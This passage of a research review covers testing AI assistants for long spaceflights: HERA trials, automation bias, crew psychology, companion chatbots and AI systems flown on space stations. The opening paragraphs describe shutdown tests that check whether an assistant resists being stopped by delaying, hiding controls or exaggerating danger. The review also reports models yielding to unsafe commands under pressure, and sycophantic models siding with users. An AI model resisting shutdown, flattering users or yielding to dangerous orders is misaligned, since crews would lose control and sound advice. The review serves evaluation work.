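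NASA requires that the crew can safely shut automation down, and a physical switch can guarantee most of that. Testers should check whether the assistant interferes, for instance by delaying, hiding the control or exaggerating the danger of going without it. They should order a shutdown when the assistant is close to finishing a long task, and also when the crew plans to replace it with another model, since Anthropic's 2025 study included threats of replacement among its pressures. The assistant should hand over its unfinished work and stop. If stopping then would endanger someone, it may give one accurate warning and should then follow the crew's decision.

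Finally, the commander may be wrong. When a carbon dioxide alarm sounds, for example, the commander might wrongly blame a faulty sensor and ask the assistant to agree. Testers can apply pressure in the order Alt used, first reassuring the assistant, then appealing to authority, then simply repeating the request. In his experiment, 74 percent of the reversals came after the reassurance alone. In robot control, Claude Fable 5.2 immediately carried out only 2 of 220 dangerous instructions, but it gave way under pressure in 54 more episodes. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes, but they also left more harmless tasks undone than the other models did.

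The assistant should stand by its assessment and suggest a check that would settle the matter, such as a reading from a handheld sensor. The commander may still have the authority to silence the alarm. Alt suggests that an override should require the person to acknowledge the specific hazard, which would at least show that the commander understood the warning. In the harmless twin, the commander produces a normal reading from a second, working sensor, and the assistant fails the test if it keeps insisting there is a leak.

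## Experiments with people in laboratories and simulated missions

An assistant can pass every test of skill and conduct and still not help a crew. Astronauts might misread its advice, follow it when it is wrong, or take longer consulting it than they would using a printed chart. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare how people handle similar faults with and without it. The best-documented comparison for spaceflight tested Daphne-AT, a Texas A&M University assistant for handling life-support faults. It helped graduate students a great deal in the laboratory, but it did not significantly change how fast experienced crews worked in HERA, NASA's simulated spacecraft.

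### How Daphne-AT works

Daphne-AT monitors live sensor readings, such as the cabin's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then compares the abnormal readings with the known patterns, or signatures, of particular faults. Rising carbon dioxide and falling oxygen, for example, might indicate a fault in the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Finally, it recommends a repair procedure for an astronaut to carry out.

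The signatures and procedures are stored in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes a graph with several hundred items and links, most of them from the procedures that HERA crews already used. The graph links each piece of equipment to the ways it can fail, and each failure to its repair.

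This design gives the software little opportunity to make up facts, but the software can recognise only the faults its designers entered. The first version also could not use the crew's own observations. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, give the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by looking at the filter, but could not enter the answer. The team began work on a version that would request the inspection and then revise its diagnosis.

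### The laboratory trial

Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) recruited 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of 25 for *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. Each person worked through five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it, using a virtual model of HERA's equipment. Testing everyone under both conditions prevents a few unusually able participants from distorting the result.

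With Daphne-AT, participants resolved an average of 4.1 of the five faults, against 2.7 without it. Their workload, self-rated on a standard NASA questionnaire, fell from 66 to 46. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for each). Texas A&M Engineering reports that participants also finished sooner. Their grasp of what was happening, known as situational awareness, rose from 4.4 to 5.2 on another questionnaire, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Because participants rated their own awareness, the score may reflect how well they thought they understood the fault.

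The improvement in faults resolved is large, but the experiments tested only good advice. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, says in TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025) that the team did not vary the assistant's accuracy in these experiments and that its answers were almost always right. If participants using a less accurate version failed whenever its advice was wrong, and did as well as in the trial whenever it was right, it would have to be right about two times in three (2.7 ÷ 4.1) to match the results without an assistant. The threshold for a spacecraft would be higher, since a wrong repair can do more damage than no repair.

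Participants left almost one fault in five unresolved, even with nearly perfect advice. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this, because the failures occurred between the recommendation and the finished repair.

### The same assistant in HERA

The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA. In the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again using the assistant for half of them. Selva and colleagues measured how fully the crew resolved each fault and how long it took.

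Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT did not significantly affect the time needed by eight crews, which included engineers and pilots. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, a conference abstract by Josan (2024), reports only 16 participants in four missions. The two figures probably cover different stages of the work. Selva mentions two HERA studies, and each HERA campaign has four missions, so eight crews would make two campaigns.

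Texas A&M Engineering does not report the times or a confidence interval, so "no significant effect" could mean that the assistant did not help, or that the trial was too small to detect how much it helped.

### Why the results differed

| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 graduate students | Engineers, pilots and other professionals |
| Period of use | About two hours | Sessions spread over 45 days |
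| Aid when Daphne-AT was absent | 10-page manual | One-page emergency chart |
| Equipment | Virtual model | Physical habitat |
| Effect on time | Faster with Daphne-AT | No significant effect |

Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience, since the HERA crews knew the habitat better and had more chances to practise with the assistant. Practice would also have helped them in the sessions without the assistant, because someone who has repaired the same unit twice may no longer need help to recognise the fault.

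The change in the printed aid could matter just as much. The laboratory manual explained how the equipment worked, what usually went wrong and how to fix it. The HERA chart, which follows space station practice, matched each pattern of readings directly to a cause and a procedure, so a single sheet of paper gave much the same help as Daphne-AT. Selva now suspects that a chart is good enough for simple or recurring faults, and perhaps faster. The team could easily test this by repeating the laboratory trial with the chart in place of the manual.

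He expects assistants to be more useful for complex faults whose cause nobody knows. This is reasonable because a one-page chart cannot cover every combination of failures. But the first version of Daphne-AT also depended on known fault signatures, so it could help least with those faults. The team did add faults that spread between systems and faults that occurred together. If the assistant sped up the crews' work on those but slowed it on simple ones, the effects could cancel out in the overall average.

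Distrust is a less convincing explanation. Josan reports average scores on a questionnaire about trust in automation of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the lower score for people working alone could easily be due to chance. Selva also found no clear difference between the laboratory and HERA, although there were clear differences between individuals.

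Dutta and colleagues found that speech recognition worked much worse in the HERA habitat, probably because of echoes. Crew members needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were full. The team eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that campaign. By 2025 Daphne-AT had a large language model to answer questions, so the older trials are weak evidence of how well crews would work with its current interface.

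Sample size limits every one of these explanations. People in one crew share training and habits, so the cautious approach is to count crews rather than individuals. With eight crews, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a time saving only if the average saving is about 1.2 times the standard deviation between crews. If that standard deviation were five minutes, Daphne-AT would have to save about six minutes per fault. A real saving of three minutes would probably go undetected, though it could matter a great deal in a cabin losing pressure.

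### A scheduling aid and a chatbot

Another experiment in HERA had the same problem. Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025), in *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, asked 16 crew members in four missions to plan a working day for their whole crew. Half of them had software aids that marked when an activity could not take place and suggested fixes for conflicts. They finished 20 percent faster and broke 33 percent fewer scheduling rules than the others, but neither difference was statistically significant.

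Scheduling aids of this kind are simpler than an AI teammate, but the trial included a control group that did the same job without help, which many AI demonstrations lack. The trial was small, with eight people in each group, so the true difference would need to be about 1.5 standard deviations to give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. NASA has since repeated the work with more planning days in HERA's seventh campaign, and *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) describes a plan to merge the two data sets. The combined data could give a clearer answer if the tasks and software were similar enough in both studies.

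In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) tested Harmony, a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, with seven people during two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. The participants asked Harmony for help with 15 imagined situations, from a dislocated shoulder to making pancakes from dried ingredients, and rated its answers. The study had no control group. Hilgers was also a member of the mission's crew, which may have led his crewmates to rate the answers more favorably.

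Ratings were positive overall, and participants got a satisfactory answer on the first attempt 71 percent of the time. All seven were satisfied with the first answer about pancakes, but, worryingly, only two were satisfied with the first answer about purifying water after a breakdown, and three with the first answer about hypothermia. Yet their stated confidence averaged higher for the water answers (69 percent) than for the pancake answers (64 percent).

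As the mission went on, participants rated Harmony lower for usefulness and for dependability (here, the feeling of being in control). Fatigue or repetitive answers could explain the decline, but the questions also changed from session to session, and the last set included water purification and hypothermia. Hilgers and colleagues did not measure whether people completed any task better with Harmony than with a handbook. The team also switched models to get faster and more relevant answers. The first model could run on the station's own computer, but its replacement needed an internet connection, so a crew on Mars could not use it.

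### When the advice is wrong or uncertain

In a later laboratory experiment, the Texas A&M team divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI agent had high, medium or low accuracy (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*). Each participant had one session in which the agent explained its recommendations and one in which it did not.

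The agent's accuracy affected how well people diagnosed the faults, how hard they had to work and how confident they were in their answers, but it did not significantly affect their trust in the agent. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that people cannot recognize bad advice. But a crew's trust should fall when an assistant becomes unreliable, and the experiment gives no assurance that it would.

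Explanations improved performance and raised trust, but greater trust helps a crew only when the advice is sound. A test for a crew system should therefore report separately how explanations affect whether people accept right answers and whether they accept wrong ones.

The same team also examined faults that the assistant could not trace to a single cause (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, 2026). Participants saw either rough verbal likelihoods for each possible cause or numerical ones with detailed reasons. They did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. This supports an assistant that shows several possible causes and the evidence for each, since a distant crew would most need help in emergencies with no clear cause.

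### Over-reliance and fading skills outside spaceflight

Medical researchers have measured how wrong advice affects trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

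People can also do worse by relying on an AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those with only conventional references scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The written cases supplied all the facts, so the result may not hold in other settings.

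Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, for example, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. The losses came mainly in decision tasks and where the AI alone did better than people alone. Where people alone did better, as in one experiment on identifying birds, the combination tended to beat both.

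People with AI still did better on average than people without it, and that comparison determines whether a Mars crew should take an assistant. But they did worse than the better partner alone, which matters for how the crew uses the assistant. If the assistant reads scans better than anyone aboard, letting an untrained astronaut overrule it freely could make the diagnosis worse. If the crew is better at spotting a faulty sensor, routinely deferring to the assistant would waste that skill. A programme can tell which case it faces only if it also tests the assistant alone on the same tasks.

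Skills can fade within months of an AI's introduction. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. It covered only three months before and three months after the introduction, a small part of the length of a three-year mission.

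Different skills may fade at different rates. In a 2014 study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. A crew that leaves diagnosis to an AI loses practice at similar mental work.

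### What a simulated mission can reproduce

HERA provides conditions that a two-hour laboratory session cannot. Space Center Houston's *HERA Groundlink* describes crews living in a small space with little privacy and a changing workload. Researchers can add lost sleep, noise, vibration and delayed communication. *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions* reports that eight HERA crews under such conditions completed only 20 to 60 percent of the tasks in one study. That leaves many unfinished tasks that an assistant might help with, though the study's figure doesn't show how the crews would have performed in comfortable conditions.

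Longer stays also show what people do when nobody tells them to use a tool. Marquez found that HERA crews chose to reschedule about one in four of their flexible activities, often by half an hour or less. Designers of an AI assistant need similar records of ordinary use, including whether the crew still consults it in the sixth week and still checks its answers.

Simulated missions lack real danger. Selva points out that researchers cannot raise the carbon dioxide or lower the oxygen in HERA, so everyone knows that the emergency is not real. In a real emergency, frightened people might accept the first answer on the screen, or they might check it far more carefully than volunteers do.

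HERA also lacks weightlessness. An astronaut in orbit may have to brace against a wall while holding a tool and reading a procedure, which could make a hands-free assistant more useful than it appeared on Earth. Aircraft flights can produce weightlessness for about 20 seconds at a time, so engineers can use them to test the physical task but not the whole diagnosis and repair.

The most serious gap may be time, since HERA's 45 days are under 5 percent of a thousand-day mission and its faults come much closer together. A crew in the Daphne-AT study handled its individual and group scenarios within weeks, while at the space station's rate an urgent incident occurs about once every seven months. The HERA crews were probably in better practice than a Mars crew would be. This could make an assistant look less useful than it is, because a crew that has not seen a fault for a year may need more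 help. It also hides the risk that the crew's skills fade while the assistant does the work.

Studies at polar stations could fill part of this gap, since winter crews live in real isolation for many months and maintain real equipment. Submarine crews could provide evidence about alarms and shift work. Neither setting reproduces the round-trip signal delay of up to 45 minutes between Earth and Mars unless researchers impose it.

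### What a crew trial would need

In the sessions without AI, crews should have an emergency chart as good as HERA's, along with the displays, procedures and delayed advice they would have on a real mission. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of AI may come from having a better manual. Some of the faults should appear on neither the chart nor the assistant's list, because handling such faults is the strongest reason to carry an AI.

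Participants should be trained as astronauts would be, both on the equipment and on the assistant's weaknesses. Marquez, Shelat and colleagues (2023) argue that accurate studies of astronaut software need astronaut-like users in an isolated, extreme setting. Students are still useful for finding confusing screens, because they are cheap to recruit and the faults they expose often have nothing to do with spaceflight. The final comparison should use the flight configuration. It should also use complete crews, because a commander may overrule a colleague who has noticed an error. Researchers should separately measure how the assistant affects relations within the crew.

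Some of the assistant's advice must be wrong, but the errors must be rare, because a crew that received false diagnoses for four of its 12 test faults would soon learn to suspect every answer. It would be better for the crew to use the assistant throughout the mission. At 10 consultations a day, a 45-day stay produces 450, so four planted errors would affect fewer than one in a hundred. Eight crews would then face 32 errors. To support a catch rate of nine in ten, they would have to catch 29 without a miss. But errors within one crew are not fully independent, so a programme would need to test more crews or make a more modest claim.

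Experimenters should deliberately vary how tired crews are. Each crew could handle comparable faults after a normal night's sleep and after a short one, with and without the assistant. If tired people benefit more from the assistant when it is right but also accept more of its errors, an average over all the sessions would hide both effects. Trials should report the worst outcomes as well as the average time, because saving two minutes on ten minor faults does not make up for shutting down a working air supply.

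To measure loss of skill, researchers should switch the assistant off without warning late in the stay and give the crew a serious fault to handle. They should compare its performance with that of a crew that had the same training but never used the assistant. Six weeks may be too short for a difference to appear, so researchers should run a longer version at a polar station, with one test before the winter, one in the middle and one at the end. If the crews that never used the assistant do better by the end, the programme could schedule regular practice without it and repeat the trial to see whether that is enough to prevent the loss of skill.

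## Effects on a confined group, and what astronauts say they would accept

An AI assistant that speeds up repairs could still harm a crew if it damaged relations among them. On a Mars flight, four people would spend about three years depending on one another for company and safety. An AI that talked with them in private, or watched them for signs of strain, could affect how they got along. The evidence on this comes mostly from isolated crews without such an AI, members of the public who have used one, and astronauts' opinions.

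### Conflict and withdrawal in small crews

Some conflict is close to certain on a long mission. NASA's evidence report *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements* (Landon, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of isolated teams. By the time 40 percent of the mission had passed (90 days in those studies), every team had had a conflict among its members or with its mission control.

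Most of these conflicts are minor. Crews on 45-day HERA missions reported a conflict only 4 percent of the times they were asked. They usually got over disagreements about work quickly, but personal ones lingered. Early tensions often came before larger ones. In another HERA study, a dispute about a task made personal friction more likely the next day, and vice versa. A lighter workload weakened this cycle.

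Trouble can also centre on one or two people. In Mars 500, a 520-day simulated flight in Moscow with a crew of six, the two most stressed and exhausted members accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts the crew perceived. One man's sleep schedule drifted from everyone else's, and he withdrew from the group. On the ISS, crew members from a minority background have reported sometimes feeling isolated.

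Such splits appear to affect the work. On a simulated spacewalk in HERA, cohesive crews met all or nearly all of their objectives, while crews with subgroups or an isolated member met about half. Success also makes a crew more cohesive, so cohesion does not explain the whole gap. But studies of HERA, Antarctic and other isolated teams found that cohesion predicted later performance more strongly than performance predicted later cohesion. Landon and colleagues warn that nobody has reliable data on the size of these effects in space.

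Researchers disagree about when crew problems tend to appear. In 2019, GeekWire reported that, according to the psychologist Steve Kozlowski, one or two people had fallen out of step with the crew at around months four to seven of every mission longer than six months. Polar researchers had earlier proposed a slump in the third quarter of a mission. But Landon and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found no typical third-quarter slump, and they report that the length of a mission predicts problems better than which quarter the crew is in. An AI monitor should therefore not be designed around a fixed schedule of when problems will appear.

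### What a monitor or companion might do

Space station astronauts have regular video calls with a psychologist on the ground. NASA keeps these private psychological conferences confidential and does not record them for research. On the way to Mars, the signal delay would rule out live conversation. An AI aboard could answer at once, and could help an astronaut prepare for an awkward talk with a crewmate or put a problem into words for the psychologist.

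It could also look for early signs of strain. Noshir Contractor, a behavioural scientist who studied HERA crews, told GeekWire that the pattern of communication is more informative than its content. Quick replies to a crewmate's messages, for example, are a healthy sign. A monitor could track the timing of messages without reading them, which would protect some privacy.

False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose a monitor checks each of four astronauts daily for 1,000 days, and 4 percent of the checks fall on a day with a conflict, as in the HERA reports. If it catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, 384 of its 512 alerts will be false, or about five every two weeks. If the alerts went to the commander or to Earth, astronauts might start hiding friction, which would make the monitor's data worse.

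Landon and colleagues note that moderate conflict about the task can stop a team from agreeing too easily on a bad plan. An AI that smoothed over every argument could remove that protection.

An AI companion might also take over roles that crew members play for one another. The anthropologist Jeffrey Johnson, who studied HERA crews, Antarctic stations and Alaskan fishing boats, found that missions went better when members took on informal roles such as joker, storyteller or peacemaker. If astronauts took their complaints and jokes to an AI instead, those roles might never develop, though no one in these studies had an AI to talk to.

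People who work in spaceflight have mixed feelings about an AI companion. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025) interviewed three astronauts and 12 other specialists. Many disliked the idea of an assistant that imitates human feelings, and most preferred a neutral one, especially in an emergency. One engineer said it would feel wrong for an assistant to read his heart rate and adjust its voice to calm him, but that he might get used to it. The paper quotes no astronauts on this subject.

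### Trials with the general public

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. People who wanted social contact more strongly tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships.

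A bigger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

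There is stronger evidence that a flattering AI can make quarrels harder to mend. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its users. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

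They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants in the first two imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, while those in the third had eight exchanges with a model about a conflict from their own lives. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the flattering model's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The table uses seven-point scales to compare people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one.

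| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to these results. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 percent more willing to come back for advice. A crew's satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor test of an AI companion, because they could favour the more harmful version.

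Cheng and colleagues compared the model with one that disapproved of what the user had done, and had no neutral comparison, so part of the gap may come from criticism that changed people's minds. The researchers also measured intentions after one session and did not check whether anyone later made peace.

### Whether trained crews would react the same way

Astronauts differ from the people in these trials because space agencies select them partly for teamwork and train them to manage conflict and work across cultures. That might help them notice when an assistant is only agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held after they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, but they did not test people with this kind of training. Expertise is also no guarantee against being misled, since even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions they believed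 came from an AI.

The setting also differs, because someone in a trial can close the chat and call a friend, whereas an astronaut near Mars has only three people to talk to and may be quarrelling with one of them. Having to work together might push the two to make up, or it might prolong the quarrel. Exposure would also be much longer, since ten minutes a day comes to three and a half hours over three weeks but about 167 hours over a thousand days.

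Crew members also share one assistant, a situation none of these trials examined. Suppose two astronauts argue over who left a hatch seal dirty, and each describes the argument to the AI in private. If it reassures both, each may return to work more convinced of being right and less willing to apologise. An assistant that knows both accounts could give more balanced advice, but it might reveal to one astronaut what the other said in confidence.

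### What astronauts told Anderson

In June and July 2025, Anderson surveyed NASA's astronauts and its analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions, for the dissertation *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026). She approached 123 people. She reports 27 participants in the methods chapter, but only 25 finished the survey, and she uses the 25 to estimate precision. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

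The survey presented four scenarios:

- managing life support, including cabin pressure and the rationing of food and water
- routine checks of propellant, trajectory and equipment
- a failed carbon dioxide scrubber with the backup already running
- a micrometeorite hole in the hull, with air escaping fast

For each scenario, respondents chose how much authority the AI should have, how reliable and explainable it should be, and whether a person should be able to override it. Anderson describes the scenarios as increasingly severe, although the life support scenario comes before the routine checks.

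Nobody chose full autonomy as the preferred role for AI in decisions. About 59 percent chose collaboration and 52 percent chose human decisions with AI as a tool, so some people evidently chose both. In every scenario, the most popular level of authority was an "assistant" that executes commands under supervision, which is more than an advisory role because the software can act once a person tells it to.

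Respondents demanded more reliability in the later scenarios, and in one of them 92 percent wanted the AI to be at least 99 percent free of errors. Up to 84 percent wanted fully explainable decisions. In every scenario, nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. Respondents accepted only minimal risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergencies, but more of them would accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments.

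These preferences are useful to designers, but they are not safety limits. An assistant that was right 99 percent of the time would make about 100 errors in 10,000 consultations, which is too many if even a few were dangerous. An override would help only if the crew noticed the error in time.

All the respondents wanted to help develop and train the system they would use, and some gave reasons in written comments. One wanted to train with the AI in many situations to learn how it behaves. Another wanted the flight version frozen so that it stayed identical to the copy on the ground. A third pointed out that current AI states falsehoods confidently, and that a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight. Opinions about explanations varied, and one respondent would accept an AI that could not explain every decision if tests showed that it outperformed humans.

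Anderson puts the margin of error at about 17.6 percentage points. That figure assumes a random sample, but four in five of the people she approached did not finish the survey, and those who did may have had stronger views on AI. Even a random sample of 27 could include no supporters of full autonomy if about one in ten of the wider group supported it.

People also do not always act as they say they would. An astronaut who insists on being able to override an AI may rarely do so after 200 days of good advice, and one who distrusts AI may come to rely on it when tired. The reported survey questions are about running the ship, so the survey does not show whether astronauts would accept an AI as a companion or as a monitor of their moods.

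### Safeguards for a system that talks with the crew

Before launch, the programme should write down who can see private conversations. The confidential psychological conferences are a good model. By default, only the astronaut should have access, and they should be able to send a conversation to the psychologist if they choose. Any exception, such as an immediate threat to someone's life, should be narrow, and the crew should agree to it in advance. NASA's crew interface standard requires automation to record its data for the crew and the ground. This makes sense for diagnosing faults, but it would expose private conversations if the same system also served as the companion, so the companion needs separate storage. Removing names would not be enough in a crew of four, because the other three could easily guess who had complained.

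Testers can measure whether the assistant treats crew members equally. They could write both sides of a quarrel, give each side to the assistant in a separate session, and have independent raters judge whether it encouraged each person to consider the other's view. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies encouraged this less often. Testers should then repeat the test with the names, ranks and nationalities swapped. They should also check that the assistant understands every crew member's accent, since someone it often misunderstands would get less help.

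Each astronaut should be able to switch off the AI's social functions without losing its help with faults or medical problems, and without the choice counting against them in later assignments. Individual switches don't work for a microphone in the galley, because one person's consent would expose everyone else's conversations. Monitoring in shared spaces should require the agreement of all four crew members, and any of them should be able to withdraw it.

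Long trials should measure psychological outcomes as well as technical ones. Researchers could track cohesion, loneliness, unresolved conflicts, shared meals, and contact with family and the psychologist, and decide beforehand how much decline would stop the trial. They should assign whole crews to have a companion or not, because one member's use of it affects the rest. A 45-day HERA mission would end before the period when Kozlowski saw people drift away from their crews, so some trials should last at least eight months, perhaps through an Antarctic winter. Near the end, researchers should switch the companion off to see how the crew copes without it.

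Few crews will be available for trials that long, so researchers will have to combine results from different sites. *Increasing fidelity in lunar and martian analogs*, a 2025 review, calls for standard protocols and attention to ethics in such studies. NASA has begun collecting a common set of team measures on the ISS and in isolated settings on Earth, and companion trials could use the same set.

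## What has been learned from AI systems already flown with crews

Astronauts have worked with AI systems in orbit since 2018. These flights involve conditions that simulated missions lack, such as weightlessness and a ship that can really fail. But the evidence is observational. No account compares crews with and without an assistant, and most accounts come from the agencies and companies behind the systems.

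### CIMON

CIMON is a talking, free-flying sphere that Airbus built for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It is 32 cm across, weighs about 5 kg and runs for about two hours on its battery, according to DLR's *Project CIMON®* (2020). It could display the steps of an experiment, take photos, play music and make small talk. Airbus' *CIMON-2 makes its successful debut on the ISS* (2020) says that it could not learn by itself and needed active human instruction. None of its listed functions involved operating the station's equipment.

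CIMON's first session, in November 2018, lasted about 90 minutes. DLR's *Technology Experiment with Artificial Intelligence 'made in Germany'* (2018) describes how it worked with the German astronaut Alexander Gerst in Columbus, the station's European laboratory. DLR's later slides list the functions the session covered, such as recognising Gerst's face and holding its position. But the European Space Agency's video of the session shows that CIMON had trouble leaving its music mode when Gerst wanted to move on, and that it then asked him not to be so mean. This was harmless, but an assistant stuck in the wrong mode during a repair could delay the crew.

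CIMON's language processing took place on Earth. Space Daily's *Crew assistant CIMON successfully completes first tasks in space* explains that its speech data went over the station's Wi-Fi and a satellite link to IBM's computers, which turned the speech into text, worked out an answer and sent back audio. With the same setup, a crew at Mars would wait at least 44 minutes for each answer when the planet is farthest from Earth. CIMON therefore showed that an astronaut could converse with a floating robot, but not that an onboard computer could run the conversation.

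CIMON-2 launched in December 2019. It flew to a particular piece of equipment and took photos and videos when the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano asked it to. Astronauts could switch on a feature that analysed the emotion in their language and gave empathetic replies. Airbus says one aim of the project is to reduce stress, but reports no measurements of stress.

Airbus reports that the team was extremely satisfied with CIMON. But an engineer whom Bensch and colleagues interviewed called the performance of voice assistants for space "consistently terrible". Some of the systems he had in mind were older ones that had to learn each user's voice, so his verdict may not apply to CIMON.

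### Robots in the cabin

NASA's Astrobees are cube-shaped flying robots about the size of a toaster. NASA sent three to the International Space Station in 2019, and they were still in use in November 2026 (Gohd, 2026, *Robot cube explores the International Space Station*). They test new technology, help people on Earth see inside the station and help with chores. They can fly autonomously, but people choose their tasks. Gohd gives no fault counts or flying hours, so we can't calculate a failure rate from their seven years of service. Flying hours matter because a robot that is docked most of the week has few chances to hit anyone.

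Japan's Int-Ball, a flying camera that reached the station in 2017, has an even narrower job. It is meant to save astronauts the time they spend filming their own work, and controllers in Japan can operate it. Its successor, Int-Ball2, arrived in 2023 and can dock and recharge without the crew's help.

Robonaut 2, a humanoid torso with two arms, arrived in 2011. It practised on a panel of switches and measured airflow from vents while people supervised it. Astronauts added legs in 2014, but the robot then developed electrical faults, and NASA brought it back to Earth for repair in 2018. A Mars crew would have to repair such a robot themselves or do without it.

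### Language models on two space stations

China put a language model called Wukong AI aboard its Tiangong station in July 2025. According to China Daily (2025), two astronauts asked it for the work schedule the day before a spacewalk, and it returned links and guidance. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* adds that it supplied a checklist for the preparations. During the spacewalk, ground teams and a robotic arm helped the crew, Business Standard reports. BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions* is less detailed and describes a larger role for Wukong, reporting that it supported the crew in the six-and-a-half-hour spacewalk.

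Wukong has one module aboard and another on the ground for deeper analysis. Its designers built it for continuous updates. These updates are convenient near Earth, but they mean that a good answer in August 2025 is only weak evidence of how well a later version will answer.

The Russian trial is more informative because a user has described its problems. GigaChat, a language model from the Russian bank Sber, left for the ISS on 27 November 2025. CIMON had debuted seven years earlier, although TASS's headline *GigaChat dispatch to ISS to be world’s first AI use in space* called this the first. The model runs on a laptop that acts as a server for three tablets, according to TASS's *GigaChat at ISS to be integrated in notebook* (2025). Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе* reports that it turns comments cosmonauts dictate as they work into records, logs radio sessions and drafts messages to Earth,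 all without ground servers.

In January 2026 the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos claimed that GigaChat made experiments about 20 percent simpler. TASS's *Баканов*, which reports the claim, gives no method or measurements. In July Sergei Krikalev, the agency's deputy head for crewed programmes, described the trial to TASS as more of a scientific experiment. A week later Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, who had just spent eight months aboard the International Space Station with the system, told reporters that it could not yet help crews in the way they wanted (Sputnik, *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手*, 2026). His assessment deserves more weight than the 20 percent figure because he had used the system and had little reason to criticise his own agency's project.

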